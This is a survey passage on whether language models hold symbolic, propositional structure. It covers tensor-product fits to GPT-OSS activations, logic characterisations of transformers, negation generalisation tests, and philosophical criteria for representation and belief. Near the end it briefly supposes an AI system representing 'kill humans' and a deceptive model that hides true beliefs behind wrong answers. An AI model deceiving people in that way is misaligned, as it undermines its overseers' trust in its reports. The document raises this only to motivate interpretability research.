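Studies disagree on whether the points between Monday and Tuesday on the circle stand for times in between. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do, because "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and concluded otherwise. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant words such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

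The researchers also tested uncertainty, with sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activation stayed on the line (the "spoke") from the centre to one of the days, rather than falling between the two, and was 21–27% closer to the centre for an even split than for a definite statement. The angle was nearly discrete and indicated a day, while the distance from the centre was graded and varied with how definite the sentence was. In this experiment, the researchers only recorded activations and did not change them.

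### Threshold units as logic gates

Networks can also do classical logic outright. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the idea that a nerve cell either fires or doesn't, so that its activity can stand for a proposition. In modern notation, a threshold unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches some threshold, and 0 otherwise. With inputs x and y that are each 0 or 1, three such units are:

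| Gate | The unit outputs 1 when |
|---|---|
| x and y | x + y ≥ 2 |
| x or y | x + y ≥ 1 |
| not x | −x ≥ 0 |

These three gates are enough to build any truth table, so a large enough net of threshold units can compute any formula of propositional logic.

Training works by small adjustments, which have no effect on a unit that only jumps between 0 and 1. Trained networks therefore use smoother functions, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that turned a probe's score into a probability. Let s = k(x + y − 1.5). With k = 1, the output is 0.62 when both inputs are 1 and 0.38 when only one is, so the unit responds gradually. With k = 20, the outputs are 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the unit is in practice an "and" gate. Inputs of 0.8 and 0.7 give exactly 0.5 for any k. Larger weights give a larger k, so training can produce either the gradual response or the gate.

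A ReLU unit can compute x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative. This is the classical "and" when the inputs are 0 or 1, and Łukasiewicz's rule for "and" in fuzzy logic when they are in between. With the same weights, the unit fits either logic depending only on the values it receives, so you cannot tell from a network's design which logic, if any, it follows after training.

### What a proof about transformers and logic covers

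Theorists have gone further and translated whole transformers into logic. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, proved that for each transformer that gives a yes/no answer about a text, there is a single logical sentence that gives the same answer for every text, whatever its length. The number of layers must be fixed, but the number of bits in each stored value may grow with the logarithm of the text's length. With a fixed number of bits, attention could not spread evenly over an arbitrarily long text, because the weight for each token would eventually round to 0. This hardly matters in practice, because the bfloat16 number format would be enough for about 10⁴² tokens.

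The variables in these sentences stand for positions in the text. Besides "for all" and "there is", the logic has a majority quantifier, M, which means "for at least half of the positions". Merrill and Sabharwal use it to pick out strings made of some a's followed by equally many b's:

M i. a(i), and M j. b(j), and there is no b before an a.

The string aaaabbbb passes, but aaabbbbb fails because only three of its eight letters are a's, and baaaabbb fails because it starts with a b. Majorities are relevant because attention takes averages. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that a circuit can compute such averages in a fixed number of steps if it has majority gates as well as "and", "or" and "not". A majority gate is a threshold unit whose threshold is half the number of its inputs.

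The theorem guarantees only that a logical sentence gives the same answers as the network, so it doesn't show that a language model is a two-valued logic program. A network whose activations held degrees of belief between 0 and 1 would also have a matching sentence, as long as it finished with a yes or a no. The sentence describes which tokens are in which positions, and no part of it has to correspond to "Riga is in Latvia" or to any activation. It might also be far too long to read. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) reports that some narrower transformers match a different logic exactly, in both directions, and that even there the formula can be exponentially larger than the network.

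The theorem also guarantees only that each of these transformers has a matching sentence. Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences have no matching transformer. Even when some transformer could do a task, training may never produce one that does. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on 19 tasks. Treated as a prediction, the circuit version of the bound rates 17 of the tasks as easy, and it was right about only 10 of the 19. The logic can express both whether most digits in a string are 1s and whether the number of 1s is odd, but the transformers learned only the first task and failed at the second even on the strings they trained on.

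Chatbots also feed their own output back in as input, which the proof does not cover. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer can carry out any computation if there is no limit on the number of such steps.

### Is the discreteness in the model or in the description?

A network's design allows both graded and switch-like codes, so researchers have to test which of them training produces. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, argues that language models learn both because language has both. "A student is" is right and "a student are" is wrong, with nothing in between, but no rule determines whether to write "fast" or "swift". A network predicts text better if it can represent the verb form as a strict choice and the adjective as a flexible one.

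Her favourite evidence comes from an older translation network. Researchers changed the value of one unit while the network translated "The interested parties" into Spanish, and the output went from "Las partes interesadas" to "Los partidos interesados". The article, noun and adjective switched from feminine to masculine. Both translations are correct, but the meaning shifted from parties in general to political parties.

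She also cites an attention head in BERT, an early transformer, that specialises in possessives. In "its giant Renton, Wash., plant", it links "its" strongly to "plant", across the five tokens between them. In GPT-2 small, a group of heads completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Together, the heads find the names, drop the one that appears twice and output the other, a procedure one could write as a short program.

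It is less tidy than a program, however. When researchers disabled some of these heads, others partly took over their function, and about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small respond to several unrelated things. Boleda accepts this but replies that the other 10% are significant, because nothing in the design forces any head to specialise.

A sceptic could say that only the observer's description is discrete. Spanish has "las" and "los" and nothing halfway, so a unit that varied smoothly would still produce one or the other. Similarly, the tidy steps in GPT-2 are the researchers' summary of what the heads do. Boleda's criterion doesn't rule this out, because it tests whether processing is local. She counts processing as near-symbolic if a small part of the network causally handles a single construction, and she admits that this definition is fuzzy. But a single unit can carry a graded value, and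 a pattern over many units can have sharply separate settings, as the eight bits for R do. The Spanish example is therefore good evidence that the cause is local, but weaker evidence that it is discrete.

A better test is to change an activation in small, equal steps and measure how later layers respond. They should change steadily if the code is graded, but stay near one state and then move quickly to the next if it is discrete. Gupta and colleagues ran this test on the circle of weekdays. As they moved the activation around the circle at layer 2, later layers changed little near each of the seven days and quickly in between, and the contrast grew from layer to layer. This pattern does not come from the labels people give the days.

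The need to print a day's name doesn't fully explain the pattern either. The prompts were sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train.", after which a weekday is an unlikely next word. A weaker version of the pattern also remained when the researchers excluded weekday words from the output, though they caution that those words account for much of the effect. Days already come in a set of seven, and the same test on colours might give a different result.

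The sceptic is therefore at least partly wrong about weekdays, but may still be right about much of the rest. A stable state for "Monday" is also less than a classical symbol, which has to combine with other symbols under general rules. One of Boleda's reviewers objected that nobody had shown these local mechanisms supporting the general rules and logical inferences that symbolic systems handle. Boleda agrees that there is much less research on this, but points to a tentative sign of it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which reuses the same circuitry for addition in very different contexts.

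## Whether patterns of numbers can hold structured symbols

To tell "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", a network needs stable patterns for the three words and a way to record which word fills which position. Cognitive scientists call this second task binding, and they have argued since the 1980s about whether a neural network can do it without implementing a symbol system. Experiments on language models now provide some direct evidence.

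### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The best-known argument against networks is in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Their target was connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by neural networks rather than by structured symbols. The argument has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
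2. The only good explanation is that both thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. Systematic thought therefore needs representations with parts.
3. The states of a neural network either lack such parts, or have them because the network is running a symbol system.
4. If they lack them, networks cannot explain thought. If they have them, the symbol system does the explaining, and the network is only the machinery underneath.

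To support the first step, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine someone who learns English from a phrase book. This person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers don't have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn are prepared to bet that animals mostly don't either, so an animal that can learn to pick a picture of a square larger than a triangle can also learn to pick one of a triangle larger than a square. An older argument started from people's ability to understand indefinitely many sentences, but a connectionist can deny that anyone really has that ability more easily than they can deny systematicity.

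The second step also applies to inference. It would be odd if someone could infer A from "A and B and C" but not from "A and B". On the classical account, a single operation extracts a part from any "and" expression, so anyone who can make one of these inferences can also make the other.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine follows a rule that whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape, it writes P, whatever P and Q stand for. The expression "A and B" physically contains the expression "A". The network has a node labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A", and exciting the first excites the second. The first node has no part that means A. Only its label does, and changing the labels wouldn't affect how the network runs.

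Spreading each node over many units doesn't help, in their view, because a pattern over a thousand units can still be a single item with no meaningful parts. Separate features for "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one loved" don't help either, because if the two are unrelated, nothing explains why a mind that has one should have the other.

They do not object to graded numbers. A classical system can use continuous quantities to decide which rule to apply, and it need not store its rules explicitly. But it must have structured representations and processes that respond to that structure. A network with graded activations could therefore count as classical if it had both.

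Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, rejected the choice in step 4. According to McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, his view is that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but are only approximately symbolic in practice. On this view, symbols are a real but inexact part of the explanation. In 1988 he also argued that a network represents the same thing differently in different contexts. For example, the difference between "can with coffee" and "can without coffee" gives one representation of coffee, and the difference between "man with coffee" and "man without coffee" gives another.

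Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that ordinary inferences would be undermined if a word's meanings in different sentences shared only a family resemblance. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time, and they saw no way for a family resemblance to guarantee that.

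Other critics attacked step 3 directly. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had often tried to build structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. The debate lacked a trained network in which anyone could check for such structure, though Smolensky had a precise proposal for what to look for.

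### Binding words to positions with a product

The simplest way to represent a sentence is to add up the vectors for its words. Let "cats" be (2, 1), "dogs" be (1, 3) and "chase" be (0, 2). Then

cats + chase + dogs = (2, 1) + (0, 2) + (1, 3) = (3, 6)

dogs + chase + cats = (1, 3) + (0, 2) + (2, 1) = (3, 6).

In this minimal example of the binding problem, the two sentences get the same vector, so no later calculation can recover who did the chasing.

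Smolensky's solution, the tensor product representation, gives a vector to each word, called a filler, and to each position, called a role. You multiply every number in a filler by every number in its role to get a grid, then add up the grids.

Let the subject role be (0.6, 0.8) and the object role be (0.8, −0.6). To keep the grids small, the example leaves out the verb, which would need its own role.

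| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats × subject | 1.2, 1.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| dogs × object | 0.8, −0.6 | 2.4, −1.8 |
| Sum for "cats chase dogs" | 2.0, 1.0 | 3.0, −1.0 |
| dogs × subject | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.8, 2.4 |
| cats × object | 1.6, −1.2 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Sum for "dogs chase cats" | 2.2, −0.4 | 2.6, 1.8 |

The two sums now differ. To find the subject of the first sentence, take the dot product of each row with the subject role:

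2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2.0

3.0 × 0.6 + (−1.0) × 0.8 = 1.0.

The result is (2, 1), the vector for "cats". Doing the same with the object role gives (1, 3), the vector for "dogs". This works because the two roles are at right angles and have length 1, so the subject role recovers all of "cats" and none of "dogs". Roles at other angles also allow exact recovery, with different weights, as long as no role is a weighted sum of the others. If there are more roles than numbers in each role vector, recovery is only approximate.

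None of the four numbers in the first sum stands for "cats" or for "subject", so you couldn't cut "cats" out of the sum as you could cut the word out of a printed sentence. But one fixed calculation finds the subject, whatever it is, and the vector for "cats" is the same in both positions. Step 2 of the argument requires this kind of relation between "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John".

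Smolensky introduced tensor product representations in 1987 as a way for networks to store structure. In a longer 1990 version, he wrote that the learning methods of the time "do not seem powerful enough" for networks to learn such representations of language on their own.

### Fitting the formula to a trained network

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, tested whether modern networks have learned them. Their method, DISCOVER, tries to replace a network's activation with the formula

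E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

Here f is a filler vector, r is a role vector and ⊗ is the multiplication shown above. The weights W and the constant b turn the grid into a list as long as the activation. They also account for the possibility that a network stores the structure in a stretched or rotated form.

The researchers choose the fillers and roles, then adjust all the numbers in the formula until its output is as close as possible to the network's activations on a set of training examples. Finally, they replace the network's activations on new examples with the formula's output and let the rest of the network continue. If the network still gives the right answer, the formula has captured what the later steps need.

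They began with small networks that copied, reversed or otherwise rearranged lists of up to six letters. For the list Q M Z C, they compared these roles:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right to left | fourth from the end | third from the end | second from the end | last |
| Bidirectional | both of the above | both | both | both |
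| Neighbours | between the start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and the end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

With bidirectional roles, the formula could replace the activations of all four network designs on all three tasks. The lowest average accuracy was 97.3%, and the other eleven averages were above 99%. The bag-of-words formula, which ignores order, failed in every case.

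This formula is quite restrictive, whereas a flexible enough one could fit almost anything. With left-to-right roles, for instance, changing the first letter from Q to V must shift the activation by the same amount whatever letters follow. In one type of network trained to reverse lists, right-to-left roles fit well but left-to-right roles fit poorly, although both schemes have six roles. The neighbour scheme, which has 729 roles, did worse than the bidirectional scheme, which has 21. The bag-of-words formula worked fairly well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter, so the networks apparently relied on order only when their task required it.

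### Sentences in seven language models

The next tests used seven language models with public weights: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Pythia-12b and Qwen3-14b. The researchers looked at the activation at the full stop, which can contain information from the whole sentence.

A separate network trained to rebuild each sentence from a single activation always succeeded on sentences like "The spy helped the poet", for every model and at all five layers tested. It was usually right more than 85% of the time on lists of three to five nouns and more than 50% of the time on more complicated sentences, counting only word-for-word matches.

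They then gave this network the formula's output instead of the real activations. It still rebuilt every simple sentence when the roles were subject, verb and object. It also did about as well on lists with bidirectional roles as it had with the real activations. On complicated sentences, roles based on word order worked clearly better than roles based on grammar, so the full stop seems to store mainly word order.

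These results show that the activations contain the structure, but not that the language models use it, because a newly trained network extracted it.

### GPT-OSS on six tasks

For a stronger test, the researchers had GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, read the formula's output. They gave the model six tasks from areas traditionally described with symbols.

| Task | Simplified example | Right answer | Accuracy of GPT-OSS |
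|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 | above 96% |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. | 76% |
| Running code | Put Q in front of the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V | above 96% |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. | 94% |
| Present tense | The detective recognized the poet. | The detective recognizes the poet. | above 96% |
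| Questions | The professor would visit the musician. | Would the professor visit the musician? | above 96% |

They replaced the activations for every part of the input that varied between problems, at all 25 layers they counted. Only the fixed instructions and worked examples kept their original activations.

The formula that worked best assumed that the activation at each token holds that token and all the earlier ones. It used roles from the task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in the list called x". Each role also specified the token where the information was stored, so "spy" had one role in the activation at "helped" and another in the activation at "poet". This formula beat the four alternatives on all six tasks. The largest drop from the unaltered model was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

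The syllogisms are the closest of these tasks to classical logic. Their roles are positions such as "the adjective in the second premise". The formula only adds up words in their positions and contains no rule for drawing a conclusion from the premises. GPT-OSS presumably draws the conclusion while producing its answer. It gets about a quarter of the problems wrong even with its own activations, so a model can evidently hold well-structured premises and still draw the wrong conclusion.

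### Changing one part of a sentence

Replacing a whole activation doesn't show that its parts matter separately. But because the formula is a sum, researchers can change one part by subtracting its term and adding another. To turn "spy" into "astronaut", they subtract the term for "spy as subject" from the model's own activation and add the term for "astronaut as subject". They do this at every token that should hold the information.

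McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each. The edits worked 90.3% of the time on average. For example, in the problem −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time.

They could also change a role while keeping the words the same. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they changed "polite" from describing the object to describing the subject, and the model answered as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the present-tense task, such edits worked in 98% of cases for adjectives, 96% for relative clauses such as "who helped the doctor" and 89% for phrases such as "near the lawyer".

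Perhaps the edits simply moved a word a few places along. To check, the researchers paired edits that make the same move in the line of words but a different move in the grammar. Take these two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, "popular" is the fifth word, and an edit can move it to eighth place, so that it describes the librarian. In the first sentence the librarian is the object of the verb, and in the second she is in the phrase that says where the tutor is. If only word order mattered, the edit vector for one sentence should work on the other. With prepositional phrases like these, the matching edit worked at least 94% of the time and the mismatched one at most 7%. With relative clauses, the mismatched edit worked in up to 61% of cases, so word order may play a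 larger part there.

The edits also suggest that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at the word's own position but spreads its grammatical role over many tokens. Changing a word only at its own position worked almost as well as changing it everywhere, but changing its role only there worked much less well.

### Pairs that the formula had never met

Fodor and Pylyshyn's worry about unrelated features is still open at this point. GPT-OSS might have patterns for "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" that share nothing. The formula could fit such a model too, because with enough numbers it can learn a separate vector for every pair.

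To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairs of words and positions while fitting the formula. For example, they might include "scientist" as an object and other nouns as subjects, but never "scientist" as a subject. The formula should still predict the activation for the missing pair if the model combines words and positions in a regular way, but not if each pair has its own unrelated pattern.

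Even then, the formula could get some sentences right by elimination. If three words are in unfamiliar positions, they must fill the three empty slots, and there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to arrange them, so a guess would be right one time in six. The researchers used this chance rate as their baseline, which is 1/n! for n words in unfamiliar positions.

They first tried the test on two networks whose structure they knew. Both networks could copy lists, and the formula matched both well when they fitted it to all the pairs. On pairs left out of the fitting, it worked for the network they had built from tensor products but failed completely for the one that had an unrelated vector for each pair.

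The language models mostly behaved like the tensor-product network. All seven did clearly better than the baseline, except at the first layer in some cases. GPT-OSS did so on every task except arithmetic. In the runs used to tune the method, the formula was right on 94% of syllogisms with two unseen pairs but on 43% of the arithmetic problems, where the baseline is 50%. The response to the worry about unrelated features is therefore good for sentences but weak for arithmetic.

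The test also depended on a setting that discourages the formula from using more numbers than it needs. In the three language models used for tuning, the formula scored 0% on sentences with unseen pairs without this setting and 86–90% with it. The setting is reasonable because a formula with too much freedom can learn the pairs one by one even when the model does not. But without the setting, the formula's failure could easily have been mistaken for a failure of the model.

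### What the formula leaves open

McCoy and colleagues chose the roles themselves. They knew that a syllogism has premises with subjects and predicates, and they wrote a procedure to label every token accordingly. A conversation doesn't come with such labels, and nobody could list its roles in advance. An earlier version of the method found roles by itself in a small network, but the researchers did not use it here. The tasks also relied on narrow templates and single-token words.

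A formula can also fit well while describing more structure than the network has. If a network records only that Q is first, a formula with the role "first, and fourth from the end" can still fit perfectly if the "fourth from the end" part has no effect. The researchers assumed the same roles at all 25 layers of GPT-OSS, which they think is probably wrong, and the formula still worked. Several other proposed ways of binding words to positions are special cases of this formula, so its success doesn't show which one a network uses.

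The formula describes the finished activation, not how the network computes it. Transformers don't normally contain a step that multiplies fillers by roles. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a complete feather rather than explaining how feathers grow.

### Negation in small networks

The test on unseen pairs withheld some combinations from the formula, but all of them may have been in the language model's training data. The evidence is less favourable for combinations that are new to the network itself. McCoy and colleagues mention earlier work in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object.

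Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) ran a clean test of this in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*. They trained small networks, including transformers with about 1.8 million adjustable numbers, to find truth values that make a formula of two-valued logic true. For "(not a) and (b or c)", a correct answer is that a is false and b is true, whatever c is. After 800,000 training examples, the standard transformer was right on 94% of new formulas.

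The researchers then trained new networks on data with one combination missing. For some networks, the data left out "not b" but included "not" with the other letters. For others, it left out "not" in front of an "or" expression. The researchers rewrote each "not (A or B)" in that data as "(not A) and (not B)", which is true in exactly the same cases, so the change removed the form of the expression but kept its meaning.

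The transformers handled "not b" and missing combinations without negation well. They failed when "not" came before an unfamiliar "and", "or" or "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both). For "not (e and b)", a standard transformer assigned true to both variables, which satisfies "e and b" but not its negation. A version with extra information about the formula's structure solved this one, as did two other network designs. But none of the designs could solve even "not (a or b)", which requires both variables to be false. The structured transformer made a true and b false.

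In classical logic, negation is a single rule that turns the value x into 1 − x, whatever expression has that value. These networks seem to have learned a separate "not" for each operator that followed it. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind should not have similar gaps, such as being able to infer A from "A and B and C" but not from "A and B".

The networks' failures show that high accuracy on new examples of familiar types, 94% here, is poor evidence that a network has learned a general rule. But we can't conclude from them that a large language model lacks a general "not", because these networks are thousands of times smaller than GPT-OSS and were trained only on formulas.

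### Attention heads that work with variables

A classical system also needs processes that respond to structure, and DISCOVER reveals little about those. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for such processes in Meta's Llama3-70B model. They gave it tasks that required it to work out an abstract rule from examples.

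A simple task of this type shows one complete example and one unfinished one:

lamp, river, lamp; stone, cloud, …

The rule is ABA, so the answer is "stone". The rule depends only on where a word repeats, so if the example had been "lamp, river, river", the rule would be ABB and the answer would be "cloud".

Yang and colleagues describe three steps, each carried out by different attention heads. In early layers, some heads replace each word with a variable, such as A or B, according to how it relates to the other words. In middle layers, other heads predict the next variable in the sequence. In later layers, a third group finds the word that variable stands for. The middle step is "structure-sensitive" by Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition because it works on the variables rather than the words.

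In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. These networks also turned words into variables, but applied the rule differently from Llama. To test whether a network relied on the variables, Li and Webb changed its activation at the third word from the average for ABA to the average for ABB, or the reverse. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the other rule's answer.

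The flip rate depended on how varied the training data were. It was near 0% with 200 training examples and 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of only 100 tokens, the flip rate was 5% with two rules and 95% with ten, but the networks with two rules still solved new problems correctly. So two networks can both get the answers right even if only one uses variables of this kind.

A low flip rate might only mean that a network stores the rule somewhere else, but a test of behaviour also suggests that networks with the small vocabulary learned which tokens go where rather than the rule. Li and Webb trained some networks on data in which each token always had the same role, A or B, and then reversed the roles. Networks with the small vocabulary failed this test, while those with a larger vocabulary passed.

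The network's design mattered much less. Removing features of the transformer that seem suited to symbols made little difference, and even a multilayer perceptron, a plain network without attention, developed the same signs of symbolic processing.

### Who was right?

McCoy and colleagues describe two main positions in the old debate. Eliminativists hold that the success of neural networks makes symbols unnecessary in theories of thought. Implementationalists, such as Fodor and Pylyshyn, hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one.

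The evidence from GPT-OSS counts against eliminativism, at least for the six tasks. Nobody gave the model roles and fillers, but a formula made of them can replace its input activations with little loss, and editing one term changes the answer as predicted. The formula also predicts activations for pairs of words and positions that weren't used to fit it, which makes it harder for an eliminativist to dismiss the formula as just a convenient summary.

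Fodor and Pylyshyn can claim some of this as support. They never denied that a network could hold structured symbols, but they argued that explaining such a network would then take more than connectionism. They also thought that systematic thought should follow necessarily from the design of the mind. But in Li and Webb's networks, the same design produced both symbolic and non-symbolic solutions, depending on the data, and Langedijk and colleagues' transformers were systematic about some operators and not others. A defender of the classical view could answer that the structure comes from the people who produce the training data, which McCoy and colleagues accept is possible.

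They favour Smolensky's third position, that networks are approximately symbolic, partly because the edits worked 90% of the time rather than always. This is weak support, because some edits would also fail on a perfectly symbolic model if the researchers had chosen slightly wrong roles or fitted the formula imperfectly.

Their other reason is better. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the network that rebuilt complicated sentences from the activations at the full stop was right 71% of the time with the real activations and 96% of the time with the formula's version of them, even though it had trained only on the real ones. The most likely explanation is that the real activations contain the role-and-filler structure with some noise, and that the formula removes the noise.

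Whether this is really a third position depends on what the noise does. If it is only error, an implementationalist can say that GPT-OSS is a symbol system on imprecise hardware. If the departures from the formula help the model with language that doesn't follow strict rules, then symbols are only part of the explanation. The six tasks can't show which is true, because a short conventional program could do all of them perfectly. For now, "approximately symbolic" describes the results best, but many different mechanisms would fit that description.

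A proposition's structure also doesn't determine whether it is true. The formula represents "Riga is in Spain" just as well as "Riga is in Latvia", because both put a city and a country into the same two roles. If a model marks one of them as true, it must use something in addition to this structure.

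## What makes an internal state represent a proposition

An activation can relate to the proposition that Riga is in Latvia in at least four ways. First, it can carry information from which someone could infer the proposition. Second, it can represent the concepts Riga and Latvia. Third, it can represent the proposition itself. Fourth, it can be involved in the model's attitude to the proposition, such as believing it, supposing it for the sake of argument or aiming to make it true. Evidence for one of these relations is not by itself evidence for the next.

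### Information, concepts, propositions and attitudes

A state can carry information without representing anything. A tree's rings carry information about its age, because a new ring forms each year. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses this example to separate information from representation, which also requires a system whose operations depend on what the state is about. No process in a tree depends on what its rings indicate about its age. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) instead distinguishes the two on the grounds that a representation can be false, whereas information in this sense is always true.

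For safety, it matters which propositions an AI system represents, not just which concepts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and a list of its active concepts would be the same in both cases.

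We also need to know the system's attitude toward the proposition. A system that represents an earthquake in Riga may believe that one has happened, give it a probability of 5%, suppose it in order to plan an evacuation, or aim to cause one. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes. Chalmers, whose long-term goal is a running log of a system's attitudes, also separates attitudes that are active now from those that the system could activate. In a neural network, the active attitudes would be in the activations and the others in the weights.

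### Harding's three criteria and the thermostat

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for activations to represent a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property.

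A thermostat seems to meet all three conditions. In a simple one, a metal strip bends as the room cools until it closes a switch that turns on the heating. The bend carries information about the temperature, and the switch uses it. If you hold an ice cube against the strip in a warm room, the heating still comes on, so the strip can also misrepresent the temperature. Chalmers accepts that a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. He calls such states generalized propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind.

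So a device as simple as a thermostat can represent something. But no part of its strip stands for "60 degrees" in a way that could combine with "yesterday" or "not", and the thermostat cannot represent the room as cold without turning on the heating. A language model's state has to pass further tests to represent a proposition in a richer sense.

Harding turns each criterion into an experiment. For information, the experiment is a probe. Let Z be the property, such as whether a statement is true, and h the activation. The information that h carries about Z is

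I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once you know the activation. If half of the statements are true, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives a probability of 0.8 to the right label has an average loss of −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits. The remaining uncertainty can't be larger than this, so the activations carry at least 0.68 bits. This criterion rules out states that vary independently of the property. A failed probe rules out much less, since a better probe might succeed.

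The criterion of use rules out information that is present but has no effect on the task. To test it, researchers edit the activation until probes can no longer detect the property, without changing anything else, and check whether the model performs worse. Harding recommends using several different probes, because nobody knows in advance how the later layers read the information. The result holds only for the task tested, since a model may use the same information for one task and not another, as Claude did with the language of the Spanish passage.

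Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which the older language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If this explanation is right, editing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. If the edit makes no difference, the explanation is wrong, at least for that activation.

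Philosophers disagree about this third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. *Use and usability* (2026) shows that the criterion depends on an assumption about what a state is for. A brain area that responds to both faces and face-like objects makes mistakes if its task is to find faces, but not if its task is to find face-like shapes. Similarly, a model trained to predict text might have a state that responds equally to facts and popular errors. That state misrepresents the errors as true only if its function is to track truth rather than what people tend to write.

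### Four further tests for belief

A state could meet Harding's criteria while representing only that a noun is plural. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what else a state would need to work like a belief. Their four criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a state can satisfy each to varying degrees.

Accuracy means that the beliefs read from the model should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy. Researchers can test for accuracy by scoring a probe on well-settled facts. This rules out states that have little to do with truth, but not a state that marks statements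 as "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners", because on settled facts these labels nearly always agree with the truth.

A probe's scores should be coherent across logically related statements. If it gives "Paris is in France" a high score, it should give "Paris is not in France" a low one, and it should give the same score to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also work on statements that join simpler ones with "and". This requirement rules out internal states that depend on wording. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence is a weak test on its own, because the statements that are true in some imaginary world are also coherent.

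Uniformity requires a model to encode truth the same way for every subject. Researchers can test this by training a probe on statements about cities and applying it to statements about plants or numbers. A model that encodes truth differently for each subject fails, though it might still keep track of the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the requirement is partly for researchers' convenience, because they need one probe that works on questions whose answers they don't know.

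Their version of use is more demanding than Harding's, since a belief should affect what a model does in many kinds of task. In one of their examples, it is raining and a user has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, a model that uses this belief might recommend the newspaper. This would be better evidence that the model uses the belief than a changed answer to "True or false?", because the user's prompt does not ask about the belief.

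The right outcome also depends on the model's goal. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would give different answers. So a wrong answer alone doesn't show that a model lacks the true belief.

### What a probe may have learned instead

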